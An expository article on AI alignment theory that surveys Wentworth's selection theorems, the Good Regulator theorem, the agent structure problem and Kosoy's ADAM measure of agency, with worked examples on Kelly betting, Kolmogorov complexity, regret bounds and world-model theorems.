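# Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth on selection theorems and the structure of agents

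## Selection theorems and the question of agent structure

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of agent a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. The process may be evolution, neural network training or market competition. An agent, loosely, is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal. In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a research programme to find such theorems. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda seeks a general theory of agents based on the mathematics of learning, and its 2023 version includes a score for how agentic a given behaviour is. Both programmes face the question of how much we can infer about a system's internal structure from its behaviour.

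Wentworth came to the subject partly from biology. In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he said that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information about nearby sugar and deciding where to swim. But their working models are systems of equations about molecules, with no term for a belief or a goal. He wants a principled way to get from the equations to the description.

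Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, calls the thing to look for the agent's "type signature". Programmers use the phrase for a specification of what a function takes in and returns. In Wentworth's use it has three parts:

- **Representation** is the data structure: whether the agent has a world model or goals at all, and what sort of mathematical object each one is.
- **Interfaces** are the inputs and outputs, both among those components and between the agent and its environment.
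- **Embedding** is the relation between this abstract picture and the neurons, transistors or molecules that implement it.

A theorem will usually assume some of this and derive the rest. Wentworth expects most results to settle one small piece each, and hopes that a handful of fundamental theorems will eventually unify them. A sympathetic reviewer who posts as DragonGod doubted, in a comment on the 2021 essay, that "agent" is the right category to start from, since base language models are powerful products of optimisation and fit it badly. If DragonGod is right, a theorem about agents could be true and still not apply to the systems people most want to understand.

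### From coherence to selection

Much of the existing material consists of coherence theorems, which concern agents that accept or refuse bets. The theorems use a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent values them, and a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent gives to possible environments before it observes anything. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. The theorems show that every undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility, using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as observations come in.

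The standard illustration is a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and three pence less, so refusing every swap dominates accepting them.

The argument so far doesn't involve selection. A selection theorem also has to assume that losing pennies makes a strategy less likely to be selected, and that the selection process can reach the better strategy. Neither is guaranteed. Evolution, for example, may be unable to reach a design with very high fitness because every design one mutation away from it is bad.

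Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on *Selection Theorems* that coherence arguments alone are not enough without a further assumption, such as a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. Someone who enjoys swapping drinks, for example, loses nothing by paying to do it. Wentworth thinks the current theorems have major problems in their implicit assumptions. They leave no room for preferences that depend on an internal state, so they fit people badly. They also fit markets badly, since a market can have no single utility function even when nobody can pump money out of it.

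A coherence theorem also specifies little about the embedding. It ties utilities and probabilities to the physical system only in that the system acts as if it had them.

### The Kelly bet

The cleanest case of selection at work comes from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who reinvests winnings over a long series of bets. Take an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, and suppose the gambler always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run about 60% of the bets win, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

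g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The table applies the same formula to other stakes. Its last column is calculated for a starting amount of $25 and exactly 180 wins in 300 bets.

| Stake | Growth of average wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Typical result from $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2% | +1.5% | about $2,280 |
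| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | about $10,500 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | under a tenth of a cent |
| 100% | +20% | total loss | nothing |

The values in the second column increase down the table even as the fortunes collapse. Staking half one's wealth gives a very high average, but nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky gamblers, and almost everyone else goes broke. In a population of gamblers with different habits, those who stake a fifth end up with nearly all the money, and the argument for this assumes nothing about what a gambler ought to want. After 1,000 typical bets, those who stake a fifth are about 160 times as rich as those who stake a tenth.

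Selection needs time and some gamblers who already stake about a fifth of their money. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) had 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, bet on this same coin. Each had $25, half an hour to play and a cap of $250 on winnings. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a steady stake of 10% to 20% would reach the cap 95% of the time, but only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. The players showed no sign of converging on better play during the session. We therefore cannot assume that real bettors behave like the survivors in the theorem until selection has removed the others.

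An observer can infer from a surviving gambler's stake what chance of winning the gambler is acting on. At even money the best stake is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, so a gambler who stakes 20% is acting as if p were 60%. Kelly showed that the growth rate is tied to information. If the coin is fair and the gambler has a tip that is right 60% of the time, the tip carries about 0.029 bits per toss, which is equivalent to the 2% growth rate.

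The theorem implies very little about the gambler's internal structure. One survivor might calculate logarithms before each bet, while another might just carry a card that reads "a fifth, on heads". Both have the same *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations and actions, whatever mechanism computes it. A printed table with an entry for every possible sequence of 300 results would also give the same policy, though it would need about 10^90 entries.

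The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The giant table has low complexity because the rule on the card generates it, so complexity in this sense is a property of the policy, not of the machinery that carries it out. *AIXI*, due to Marcus Hutter, is a model of an ideal agent. Its prior favours environments that short programs can generate, with each extra bit of program roughly halving the weight, and it chooses the action that maximises expected reward under that prior. No computer can run it. AIXI's definition includes a world model and a search over plans, but a table of its first thousand choices would implement the same policy for those thousand steps without either.

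### A theorem that reaches inside

Wentworth has one result that does go beyond behaviour. It began as a repair of a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby about regulators, which are things that keep an outcome steady. In a much-cited paper, they claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but they proved something far weaker. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) explains that, under their proof, the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. In a comment there, Richard Kennaway objected that even this does not cover an ordinary thermostat, which senses the room's temperature but not the disturbances that change it.

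In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objects that a regulator which merely copied its input would count as a "model" on this definition. He first patches the proof so that the regulator may have imperfect information. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) points out that the patched version still concerns only behaviour. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also doubt that the original generalises easily, because research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. They recover a similar intuition in a different way.

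Wentworth's stronger version, usually called the Gooder Regulator Theorem, adds time and memory. The regulator receives some data X and keeps a summary M. Later it receives further data Y and must act on M and Y alone. The payoff depends on the action, on the hidden state S of the system, and on Y, so Y in effect determines which game the regulator is playing. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that M holds as little information as optimal play allows. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, the optimal action must differ for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities for S given X), up to a choice of encoding.

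A small example (not Wentworth's) shows why. Let S be whether it rains tonight, X a morning of instrument readings, and Y the price, announced at noon, of a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The best policy buys whenever the probability of rain exceeds the price. If one morning's readings imply a 62% probability and another's imply 68%, a price of 65 cents makes the ticket worth buying only on the second morning, so M has to distinguish them. Two mornings with quite different readings that both imply 62% lead to the same decision at every price, so a minimal M has to merge them and keep only the probability of rain. If the price were always 50 cents, M would need only one bit, recording whether the probability exceeds 50%, and few people would call that a model of the weather.

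This conclusion does concern internal structure, but it is limited to a world model and doesn't establish a goal or a search process. The setup also assumes that the regulator has a separate memory, which one would have to locate in a brain or a neural network. Because the theorem contains no selection process, the pressure towards a model comes from the stipulated scarcity of memory, a bottleneck that Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, himself calls "somewhat-artificial".

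### The agent structure problem

The general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture is older than the programme. *Agent structure problem* traces it, within this field, to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. He did not accept a giant lookup table, an apparent counterexample, as a refutation, because filling in the table might itself take an agent-like search, and he was willing to look for the architecture in a program's causal history as well as in the program.

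Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, works from a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof. The hope is to prove that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or the optimisation gets stronger.

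Wentworth is fairly strict about what counts as agent structure. A search process must accept a broad range of problems and return a plan for each, though it need not try every action in turn. A world model must take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Each must sit behind a *Markov blanket*, a boundary that carries all the statistical influence between a part and everything outside it. The search process's only input across this boundary is a problem, and its only output is a plan. Showing that a system behaves as if it had these parts is not enough, which rules out the coherence theorems and the original Good Regulator Theorem.

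In the comments, Alex Flint described a procedure that seems to be a problem for any proof of agent structure from optimality alone. It starts with any plan, samples some candidate world models, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and nudges the plan in the direction each model recommends, weighted by its score. It then repeats this with fresh samples. Flint argued that the procedure converges on the same plan as an agent that first forms its beliefs and then searches, but it never holds an overall picture of the world in memory, and it needs more computation. He added that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. Efficiency would then play the same role as it does in the Gooder Regulator Theorem.

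He also proposed cases of steering without planning, such as a virus that steers a population into coughing. Adam Jermyn replied that immune systems and vaccines would defeat a virus that stayed the same, so it does not steer robustly. A virus that evolves is harder to classify, and Jermyn said he was confused about whether natural selection has a world model.

Wentworth had already argued in the 2021 follow-up that the most important theorems would probably concern broad and robust optima rather than exact ones. An optimum is *broad* if small changes to the system's parameters reduce performance only slightly, and *robust* if the same is true of small changes in the environment. Evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) can hardly find an optimum unless nearby parameter values also perform fairly well. They also work from finite samples of the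 environment, and the noise in those samples favours designs that do not depend on the details of the noise.

Robustness is a reason to expect search. A choice fixed during training has to work in every environment the system may meet, while a choice made on the spot can use local information. The more the best action depends on what the system can observe, the more useful it is to leave some of the optimising to the system itself. Breadth is supposed to be a reason to expect separate modules. If a module has many internal parameters and a narrow interface, many changes to those parameters won't affect the interface, and so won't affect the rest of the system.

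Wentworth calls his arguments about breadth hand-wavy, and the one that includes a calculation does not work as stated. For two parameters, the determinant of the curvature matrix at a peak is ab − c², where a and b are the curvatures along each parameter and c measures their interaction. He concludes that the peak is broadest when c is small. But the determinant is largest at c = 0, and a larger determinant means a smaller region of near-optimal parameters. With a = b = 1 and c = 0.8, the region has about 1.7 times the area it has with no interaction. Interaction does raise the curvature in the steepest direction from 1 to 1.8, so his conclusion holds only if selection depends on that direction and not on the size of the region. The better evidence for modularity comes from simulations, in which goals that vary in a modular way lead to the evolution of modular systems. Wentworth knew of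 no general theorem that explains this result.

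## Kosoy's definition of agency

Kosoy's measure of agency depends only on a system's policy, so the gambler's card and the giant table that implements the same rule get the same score. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls the underlying problem "descriptive agent theory". AIXI shows what an ideal agent would do given a utility function, but real agents are not ideal, and their utility functions have to be inferred. A descriptive theory would determine whether an arbitrary system is an agent and, if so, what it wants and believes. Kosoy would use such a theory to learn what people value, by treating them as agents, and to study agents that form by accident, through evolution or inside a trained AI system. She cites Wentworth's programme as related to the second use.

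### The Legg-Hutter measure

An obvious starting point is the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It is a policy's expected reward, averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

Here π is the policy, ν ranges over the environments, K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in ν. AIXI has the highest possible score, as Orseau and Ring note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), so the measure indicates how close any other policy comes to the ideal.

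Kosoy objects that the score depends on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. This choice hardly matters for Kolmogorov complexity. If a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages adds at most 100 bits, which is negligible for an object of a million bits. But in the Legg-Hutter formula the complexity is in the exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this notion of intelligence is entirely subjective. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI repeats one action forever because it expects any other to lead to an inescapable hell, and the measure ranks this as the most intelligent behaviour possible.

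She also objects that the measure builds in a goal. The reward is part of what the agent observes, and a policy that pursues anything else scores low however well it does so. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* makes the same complaint, arguing that it would be silly to call a machine that fills the world with paperclips stupid because it makes few staples. The essay proposes scoring agents on things that help with almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) looks for a single reward that is not arbitrary, while Kosoy lets the goal vary and searches for the one that best explains the policy.

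### Goal-directed intelligence

If the goal can vary, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. By that standard, even a rock behaves optimally. A strange prior can have the same effect. If an agent is certain that any change of habit leads to disaster, keeping its habits is optimal given its beliefs.

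In an earlier short post, Kosoy tried to exclude such explanations by requiring the goal and the prior to be much simpler than the policy. But the phrase "the best policy for this goal and this prior" already describes the policy, so judged by length alone, the policy can't be much more complex than the two together. Her first answer was to define a cost C that combines the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. Time enters as a logarithm, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing down n bits. A goal can therefore have a low C even when achieving it requires a policy with a high C.

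She later noticed that the idea also works with unlimited computation, provided that the prior is uncomputable. AIXI's prior, known as the *Solomonoff prior*, is. "The best policy for this goal and this prior" is then a perfectly clear description, but it isn't a program, and Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs. In this version a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

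K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly ζ predicts data from ζ₀. This term penalizes dogmatic priors.

### ADAM

The 2023 agenda has a revised version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure or ADAM. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives it, tentatively, as

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

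M is a universal Turing machine, and each M has its own Solomonoff prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on the utility function U under that prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal and the machine. So we take the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π, subtract the complexity of the goal and the prior, and choose the goal and prior that maximize the difference.

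The utility function assigns each infinite history of observations and actions a number between 0 and 1. It must be computable, meaning that a program can work out this number to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the history. A function that assigns 1 if an alarm never sounds and 0 if it ever does is not computable, because the alarm could still sound after any finite period of silence. Giving later alarms less and less weight would make the function computable.

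Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, and no shorter policy achieves a certain goal as well. If the goal and prior together take 200 bits to describe, the difference is 800. Some other goal might give a larger difference, so the policy's score is at least 800. The table compares this explanation with some worse ones. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

| Policy and supposed goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Goal and prior | Difference |
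|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, with a simple goal that is hard to achieve | 1,000 bits | 200 bits | 800 |
| The same policy, "do exactly what this policy does" | 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |
| The same policy, "all outcomes are equally good" | a few bits | a few bits | about 0 |
| A rock, "stay put" | at most 10 bits | a few bits | less than 10 |

The rock's score cannot be much above 10 for any goal, because the rock's own policy always counts as one that does at least as well. For the same reason, no computable policy's score can exceed the policy's complexity by more than a constant.

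The minimum in the formula keeps irrelevant detail from increasing the measured agency. Suppose the first policy also adds arbitrary movements that take 600 bits to describe and don't affect how well it achieves the goal. The whole policy now takes 1,600 bits to describe, but the shortest one that does as well still takes 1,000, so the simple goal still gives 800. Kosoy informally describes ADAM as counting the bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

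### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot determine a utility function. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help much, because "this person wants to do exactly what they do" is about as simple as any other complete account of the behaviour.

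*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes the opposite position. ADAM measures the largest gap between the complexity of a goal and the complexity of a policy that achieves it equally well, rather than finding the simplest complete account, and the contrived goal leaves no gap. A commenter on the earlier definition objected that any policy can be wrapped in a reward for following it, at an overhead of only a few bits. Kosoy replied that even this is far too much, because a goal counts as an explanation only if the overhead is well below zero, meaning that the goal is much shorter than the policy.

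This deals well with the contrived goal, but it doesn't show that ruling out contrived goals leaves only one. Two very different goals might produce gaps of about the same size.

Kosoy tried to settle this in an ideal case with a uniqueness conjecture. The conjecture concerns a policy that is exactly AIXI's policy for some computable utility function, with the prior held fixed. It states that any two utility functions that fit such a policy are *locally equivalent*, meaning that among histories that share a long enough beginning, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

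A reader who posts as Frank_R raised two doubts. The first was that squaring a utility function leaves its maximum in the same place. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. For example, a guaranteed utility of 0.6 beats an even chance of 0 or 1, but after squaring, the guaranteed option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5. Frank_R also suggested that one might alter the utility function in places the optimal policy never reaches. If that policy never takes some action, setting the utility of everything after that action to zero doesn't change which policy is optimal. Kosoy agreed and marked the conjecture as false.

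She suggested several repairs, including utility functions that depend only on observations. Another commenter then constructed a counterexample to that repair using the utility functions 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), where k is the number of times a particular observation occurs before the first different one. Under a suitable prior, always taking the same action is best for both. Matching them at a run of length n requires a multiplier of (3/2)^n, so no single multiplier works for all long runs. The commenter conceded that this policy is very simple and has a low score, which leaves open whether uniqueness holds for policies with an infinite score.

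Even a proof for that case would not apply directly to people. Kosoy expects near-perfect inference of a utility function only as the score grows without limit, and thinks errors at any finite score could matter.

### Other properties and open problems

Changing the reference language changes a policy's ADAM score by at most a constant, which addresses her first objection to Legg and Hutter. The choice of prior is now part of the explanation, and an odd choice carries a penalty in bits. AIXI's score is infinite for a suitably difficult goal, because no program of any length does as well. The goal must be difficult, since the commenter's example shows that AIXI's policy can be trivial for some utility functions. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, though Kosoy does not know how densely the possible scores are spaced.

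She also considers a version that replaces the shortest adequate policy with the probability that a randomly drawn program performs as well. Many long programs could together make success likely even if no short program succeeds. It is an open problem whether the two versions always agree to within a constant.

A policy that reads its actions from a list of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, so the upper bound on its agency is very high, but Kosoy expects most such policies to have almost no agency. She also conjectures that the average agency of the policies a randomised program produces cannot much exceed the complexity of that program. If so, a selection process that yields highly agentic policies must be more than a short program with some coin flips.

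The upper bound on the score is easy to calculate for machines with a finite number of internal states. A machine with 1,024 states, two observations and two actions needs a table of 2,048 entries. Each entry takes 10 bits for the next state and one for the action, for a total of 22,528 bits. With n states the total grows like n log n, and Kosoy asks whether scores can come close to that. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader suggested that the bound is much lower, because a short program could try every machine up to a given size and copy the best. Kosoy replied that the program could not identify the best machine, because measuring performance involves the uncomputable Solomonoff prior.

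### Short programs that search for a long time

ADAM has a more serious weakness, which is that a powerful optimiser can have a very short description. A program that plays perfect chess needs only the rules and a routine that searches every line of play to the end. No computer could finish the search, but ADAM sets no time limit. If the program is 3,000 bits long, perfect chess cannot score much above 3,000.

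A commenter generalized the argument using computable approximations to AIXI. Such a program contains a search routine, a goal and a number that sets the search's thoroughness. The Ackermann function turns a small input k into an enormous number, so specifying the thoroughness takes only about log k bits. Suppose the routine takes 500 bits, the goal 10,000 and the thoroughness 10. The whole policy then takes 10,510 bits, and subtracting the goal's 10,000 leaves a score of at most about 510, however well the policy pursues that goal. The commenter argues heuristically that the score under any other goal is at most about 1,010.

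Kosoy agreed that this was important and said she expected the version with unlimited computation to be only a toy model. A realistic version would penalize computation, as her earlier cost C does. Until someone develops that version, a low ADAM score is poor evidence that a system is not an agent. A high score is more informative, because it means that some fairly simple goal is hard to achieve equally well with any short program, even one with unlimited running time.

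Commenters on the post have raised these objections and counterexamples, but none of the comments proves the conjectures. In a later review of the post, Kosoy wrote that the agenda still had more problems ready to work on than researchers to take them up.

### A measure based on prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the behaviour we would predict if the system acted at random with the behaviour we would predict if it pursued a given goal with some level of competence and was otherwise as random as possible.

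In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

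MEG is much easier to use than ADAM. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for it and test them in small simulated environments. When the goal is unknown, MEG uses the best-fitting utility function from a chosen class, so the result depends heavily on that class. If the class includes a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does, any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score. ADAM's complexity penalty is meant to prevent this.

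The two measures also give different results when a task repeats. A mouse that makes 1,000 such choices and always goes to the cheese has a MEG score of about 693, because each choice adds evidence that it is after the cheese. Its ADAM score stays low, because the rule "go towards the cheese" is equally short for one choice or a thousand.

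## Whether the definition yields selection theorems

In one line of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests that a descriptive theory of agents would help explain how agents form by accident, and mentions Wentworth's programme in a parenthesis. Wentworth was among the people who reviewed the draft. We have found no fuller comment by Kosoy on selection theorems, and no reply by Wentworth. But ADAM has a precise definition, so we can work out what it implies about the survivors of a selection process.

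### A derivation from ADAM

The following argument is a reconstruction, not something Kosoy states. ADAM subtracts the complexity of a goal and prior from the length of the shortest policy that does as well, and takes the largest such difference. Suppose a selection process keeps only policies whose expected utility is at least t, for a computable utility function U and the Solomonoff prior of a universal machine M. Suppose also that every policy that reaches t takes at least c bits to describe. Then every survivor π satisfies

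g(π) ≥ c − K(U, M).

The proof starts from the fact that any policy that does at least as well as π also reaches t, and so takes at least c bits. The minimum in ADAM's definition is therefore at least c. The score is the largest difference over all goals and machines, so it is at least the difference for this U and this M.

For example, if a lock has a random 1,000-bit key, only a policy that contains the key can reliably open it on the first attempt, so c is about 1,000. But the description of the goal or the prior also has to contain the key, so the guaranteed score after the subtraction is about zero.

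A high guaranteed score requires a goal that is easy to describe and hard to achieve. Such goals exist, since for some simple goals no computable policy does as well as AIXI. Only finitely many policies have descriptions shorter than c bits, so even the best of them does worse than AIXI, and a standard set between the two excludes them all. As the standard approaches AIXI's performance, the guaranteed score rises without limit. Wentworth hoped for a theorem of this form, in which agent structure becomes more certain as the optimisation gets stronger, but this result concerns a score for behaviour.

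Real selection happens in a particular environment, while the Solomonoff prior averages over all computable ones. If the actual environment is computable, we can design a universal machine that gives it 99.9% of the weight and the others 0.1%. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the other environments can change an expected utility by only about 0.001. The argument still works if policies that miss the standard by that little also need c bits. However, K(U, M) now includes a description of the environment. Kosoy also points out that assuming a computable world excludes any world that contains another AIXI.

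The guarantee for a single computable environment is very weak, because a short program can search through every plan in it, as in the chess example. The shortest policy that meets the standard is therefore only slightly longer than the descriptions of the goal and the environment combined. The guaranteed score stays low however demanding the task is, unless the standard is extremely close to perfect performance.

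Kosoy's conjecture about randomised programs leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the history of life amounts to a short set of physical laws plus many random events. If the conjecture is true, the average ADAM score of evolved organisms cannot much exceed the length of a program that simulates those laws and picks out an organism. That would be awkward for a measure that is supposed to apply to evolved agents.

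Kosoy already favours the remedy, a complexity measure that counts computation as well as program length. The two lines of proof don't depend on how we measure complexity, so they would still hold. An exhaustive search would then count as very complex, and the guaranteed score could be high. The difficult part would be proving that no low-complexity policy meets the standard.

Even a high guarantee would not determine the survivor's goal. Suppose selection favours animals that eat ripe fruit, in a forest where ripe fruit is red and nothing else is. An animal that looks for ripe fruit and an animal that looks for red things do equally well under this selection, though they would behave differently if another red object appeared in the forest. The derivation shows that "eat ripe fruit" is a fairly good explanation of both animals, but ADAM uses the best explanation, which for the second animal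 may be "find red things".

The guarantee also implies nothing about internal structure, since ADAM scores only behaviour. Look-up tables can pass even the strictest selection described above. A computable utility function depends almost entirely on a finite part of the history, so a large enough table of AIXI's early choices will meet any standard below AIXI's performance.

### Regret bounds

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also contains a different kind of selection argument, based on regret. An agent's regret is the amount it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. A *regret bound* is a limit on this loss that holds for every environment in some class. For example, if total regret after T steps is at most 2√T, the agent can lose up to 200 points in 10,000 steps and up to 2,000 in a million. The maximum average loss per step falls from 0.02 to 0.002 as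 the agent learns.

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected utility under its prior, does well on average across the possible universes in that prior. But we observe only one universe. Kosoy asks why a Bayes-optimal algorithm should do especially well in it, and why algorithms that do well in it should be Bayes-optimal. The second question is about selection, because evolution and training select for performance in the actual world.

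Regret bounds give a partial answer. No agent can outperform one that already knows the environment. So if a learner's regret is below some small bound in every environment in a class, its average regret under any prior over the class is also below that bound, which makes it nearly Bayes-optimal for that prior. But the argument requires low regret in every environment in the class, and selection may have tested the learner in only one.

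Kosoy cites humans as evidence that selection can nevertheless produce such learners. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be reasonably good at writing code and designing rockets. She takes this as a hint that some guarantee of this kind is a key property of intelligent agents. It is only a hint, because lions evolved in the same environment without developing these abilities, so success there was evidently not enough to ensure general learning ability. A selection theorem would need some further condition that humans met and lions did not.

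Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls *traps*, are also an obstacle to proving regret bounds. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. In one world the left door leads to permanent reward and the right door to none, and in another the doors are swapped. An agent that chooses left with probability q loses a fraction 1 − q of the reward in the first world and q in the second, so it loses at least half in one of them. AIXI's prior includes both worlds, so AIXI has no regret bound over all computable environments.

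Passwords are a problem even in environments without traps. A terminal with a random 30-bit password takes little more than 30 bits to describe, and anyone who knows the password can enter it in 30 steps, but an agent that doesn't know it needs about half a billion attempts on average. Regret therefore can't have a bound that grows only modestly with the complexity of the environment and the time needed to navigate it. Kosoy proposes treating the password as randomness that no agent could be expected to infer, and measuring regret only against the structured part of the environment.

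### Limiting the length of the program

Other researchers have tried more directly to infer an agent's structure from its performance. Alex Altair led a team of six on the agent structure problem at AI Safety Camp in early 2024, and set out a framework in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The framework runs every policy in some class in every environment in another class, and keeps the policies that perform well and whose descriptions are not too long. With two possible observations per step, a look-up table needs about a million entries for its 20th step alone, and the number doubles with each further step, while a planner's code can stay the same length.

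This limit can exclude tables because, unlike ADAM, it applies to the program that actually runs.

In Altair's working definition, an agent has a world model, a planner that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and some record of what the agent values. A policy's degree of structure would range from perhaps 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The desired theorem would give the least structure a surviving policy could have, as a function of the length limit, the running time and the shortfall from ideal performance. Ideally, this minimum would approach 1 as the policies run for longer and the shortfall shrinks.

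The details of the filter matter. If every environment were a maze without loops, a policy that kept to the left wall would solve them all without being much of an agent. If the length limit is too strict, no policy performs well, so Altair sets it above the length of a real agent. Altair would also weight the environments by probabilities that an agent could reasonably anticipate, and thinks uncomputable probabilities seem unfair. Excluding them would rule out the Solomonoff prior, which ADAM depends on.

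Altair says that the proposal is not yet a conjecture, because most of its objects, including the degree of structure, lack definitions. Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. One might start from Flint's procedure, which improves a plan by sampling world models and never assembles an overall picture. Its code could be short, so a limit on length would not exclude it. The problem of the ripe fruit also remains, since Altair notes that a policy that scores well on one utility function may be pursuing another that is sufficiently similar.

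### World models and predictive memory

Several existing theorems concern world models. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) connected low regret under interventions (changes imposed from outside, such as closing a road) with having a causal model of the environment. Richens and colleagues warn in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that this connection makes some arguments circular. If adapting to interventions amounts to having a causal model, a proof that an agent has such a model can't start by assuming that the agent adapts.

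The 2025 theorem instead assumes competence at a wide range of goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment must also be *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and must do well at every goal up to a certain depth, which measures how far ahead the goal requires it to reason. Under these assumptions, an observer can reconstruct the environment's approximate transition probabilities from the policy.

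Suppose a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. The agent must correctly predict whether the gate will open more than k times in 100 pulls, then pull the lever 100 times. A competent agent answers "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 upwards. By varying k, an observer can find where the answer changes and infer that the probability is about 0.7. With a single pull, the observer would learn only whether the probability is above a half, which is one reason why success at short-term goals implies so little about world models.

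The reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so a look-up table with the same policy contains the same model in this sense. As with ADAM, the result is about behaviour. If an agent has false beliefs and its choices fit a mistaken model of the world closely enough, the procedure in *General agents contain world models* returns the mistaken model.

The requirement that the environment be communicating rules out traps. Kosoy considers this assumption obviously false in the real world, where people can walk off cliffs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions. Besides the extensions named in its title, it proves that an observer could compute a world model even from an agent competent at a narrower range of goals.

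Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses Wentworth's term and proves several "selection theorems" for agents that may act randomly and need only do well on average. In the fully observed case, the tests are bets like the one about the lever, covering every combination of state, action and next state. If average regret is 1%, the theorem limits the average error in the reconstructed probabilities to about 0.15 for bets on 100 attempts and 0.03 for bets on 10,000, ignoring a small correction.

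Those figures are less impressive in a large world. Suppose there are 100 states and each action leads with certainty to one particular next state. For any state and action, the other 99 states never follow. An agent that always declares "at most k" and then wanders at random wins every bet about those 99 and loses nearly every bet about the remaining one, so its average regret is just under 1%, although it knows nothing about this world. Guessing zero for every transition probability would also give an average error of only 0.01. The theorem is still correct, but it is evidence of a useful world model only when average regret is well below 1 divided by the number of states. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by requiring competence at every goal, which this agent lacks.

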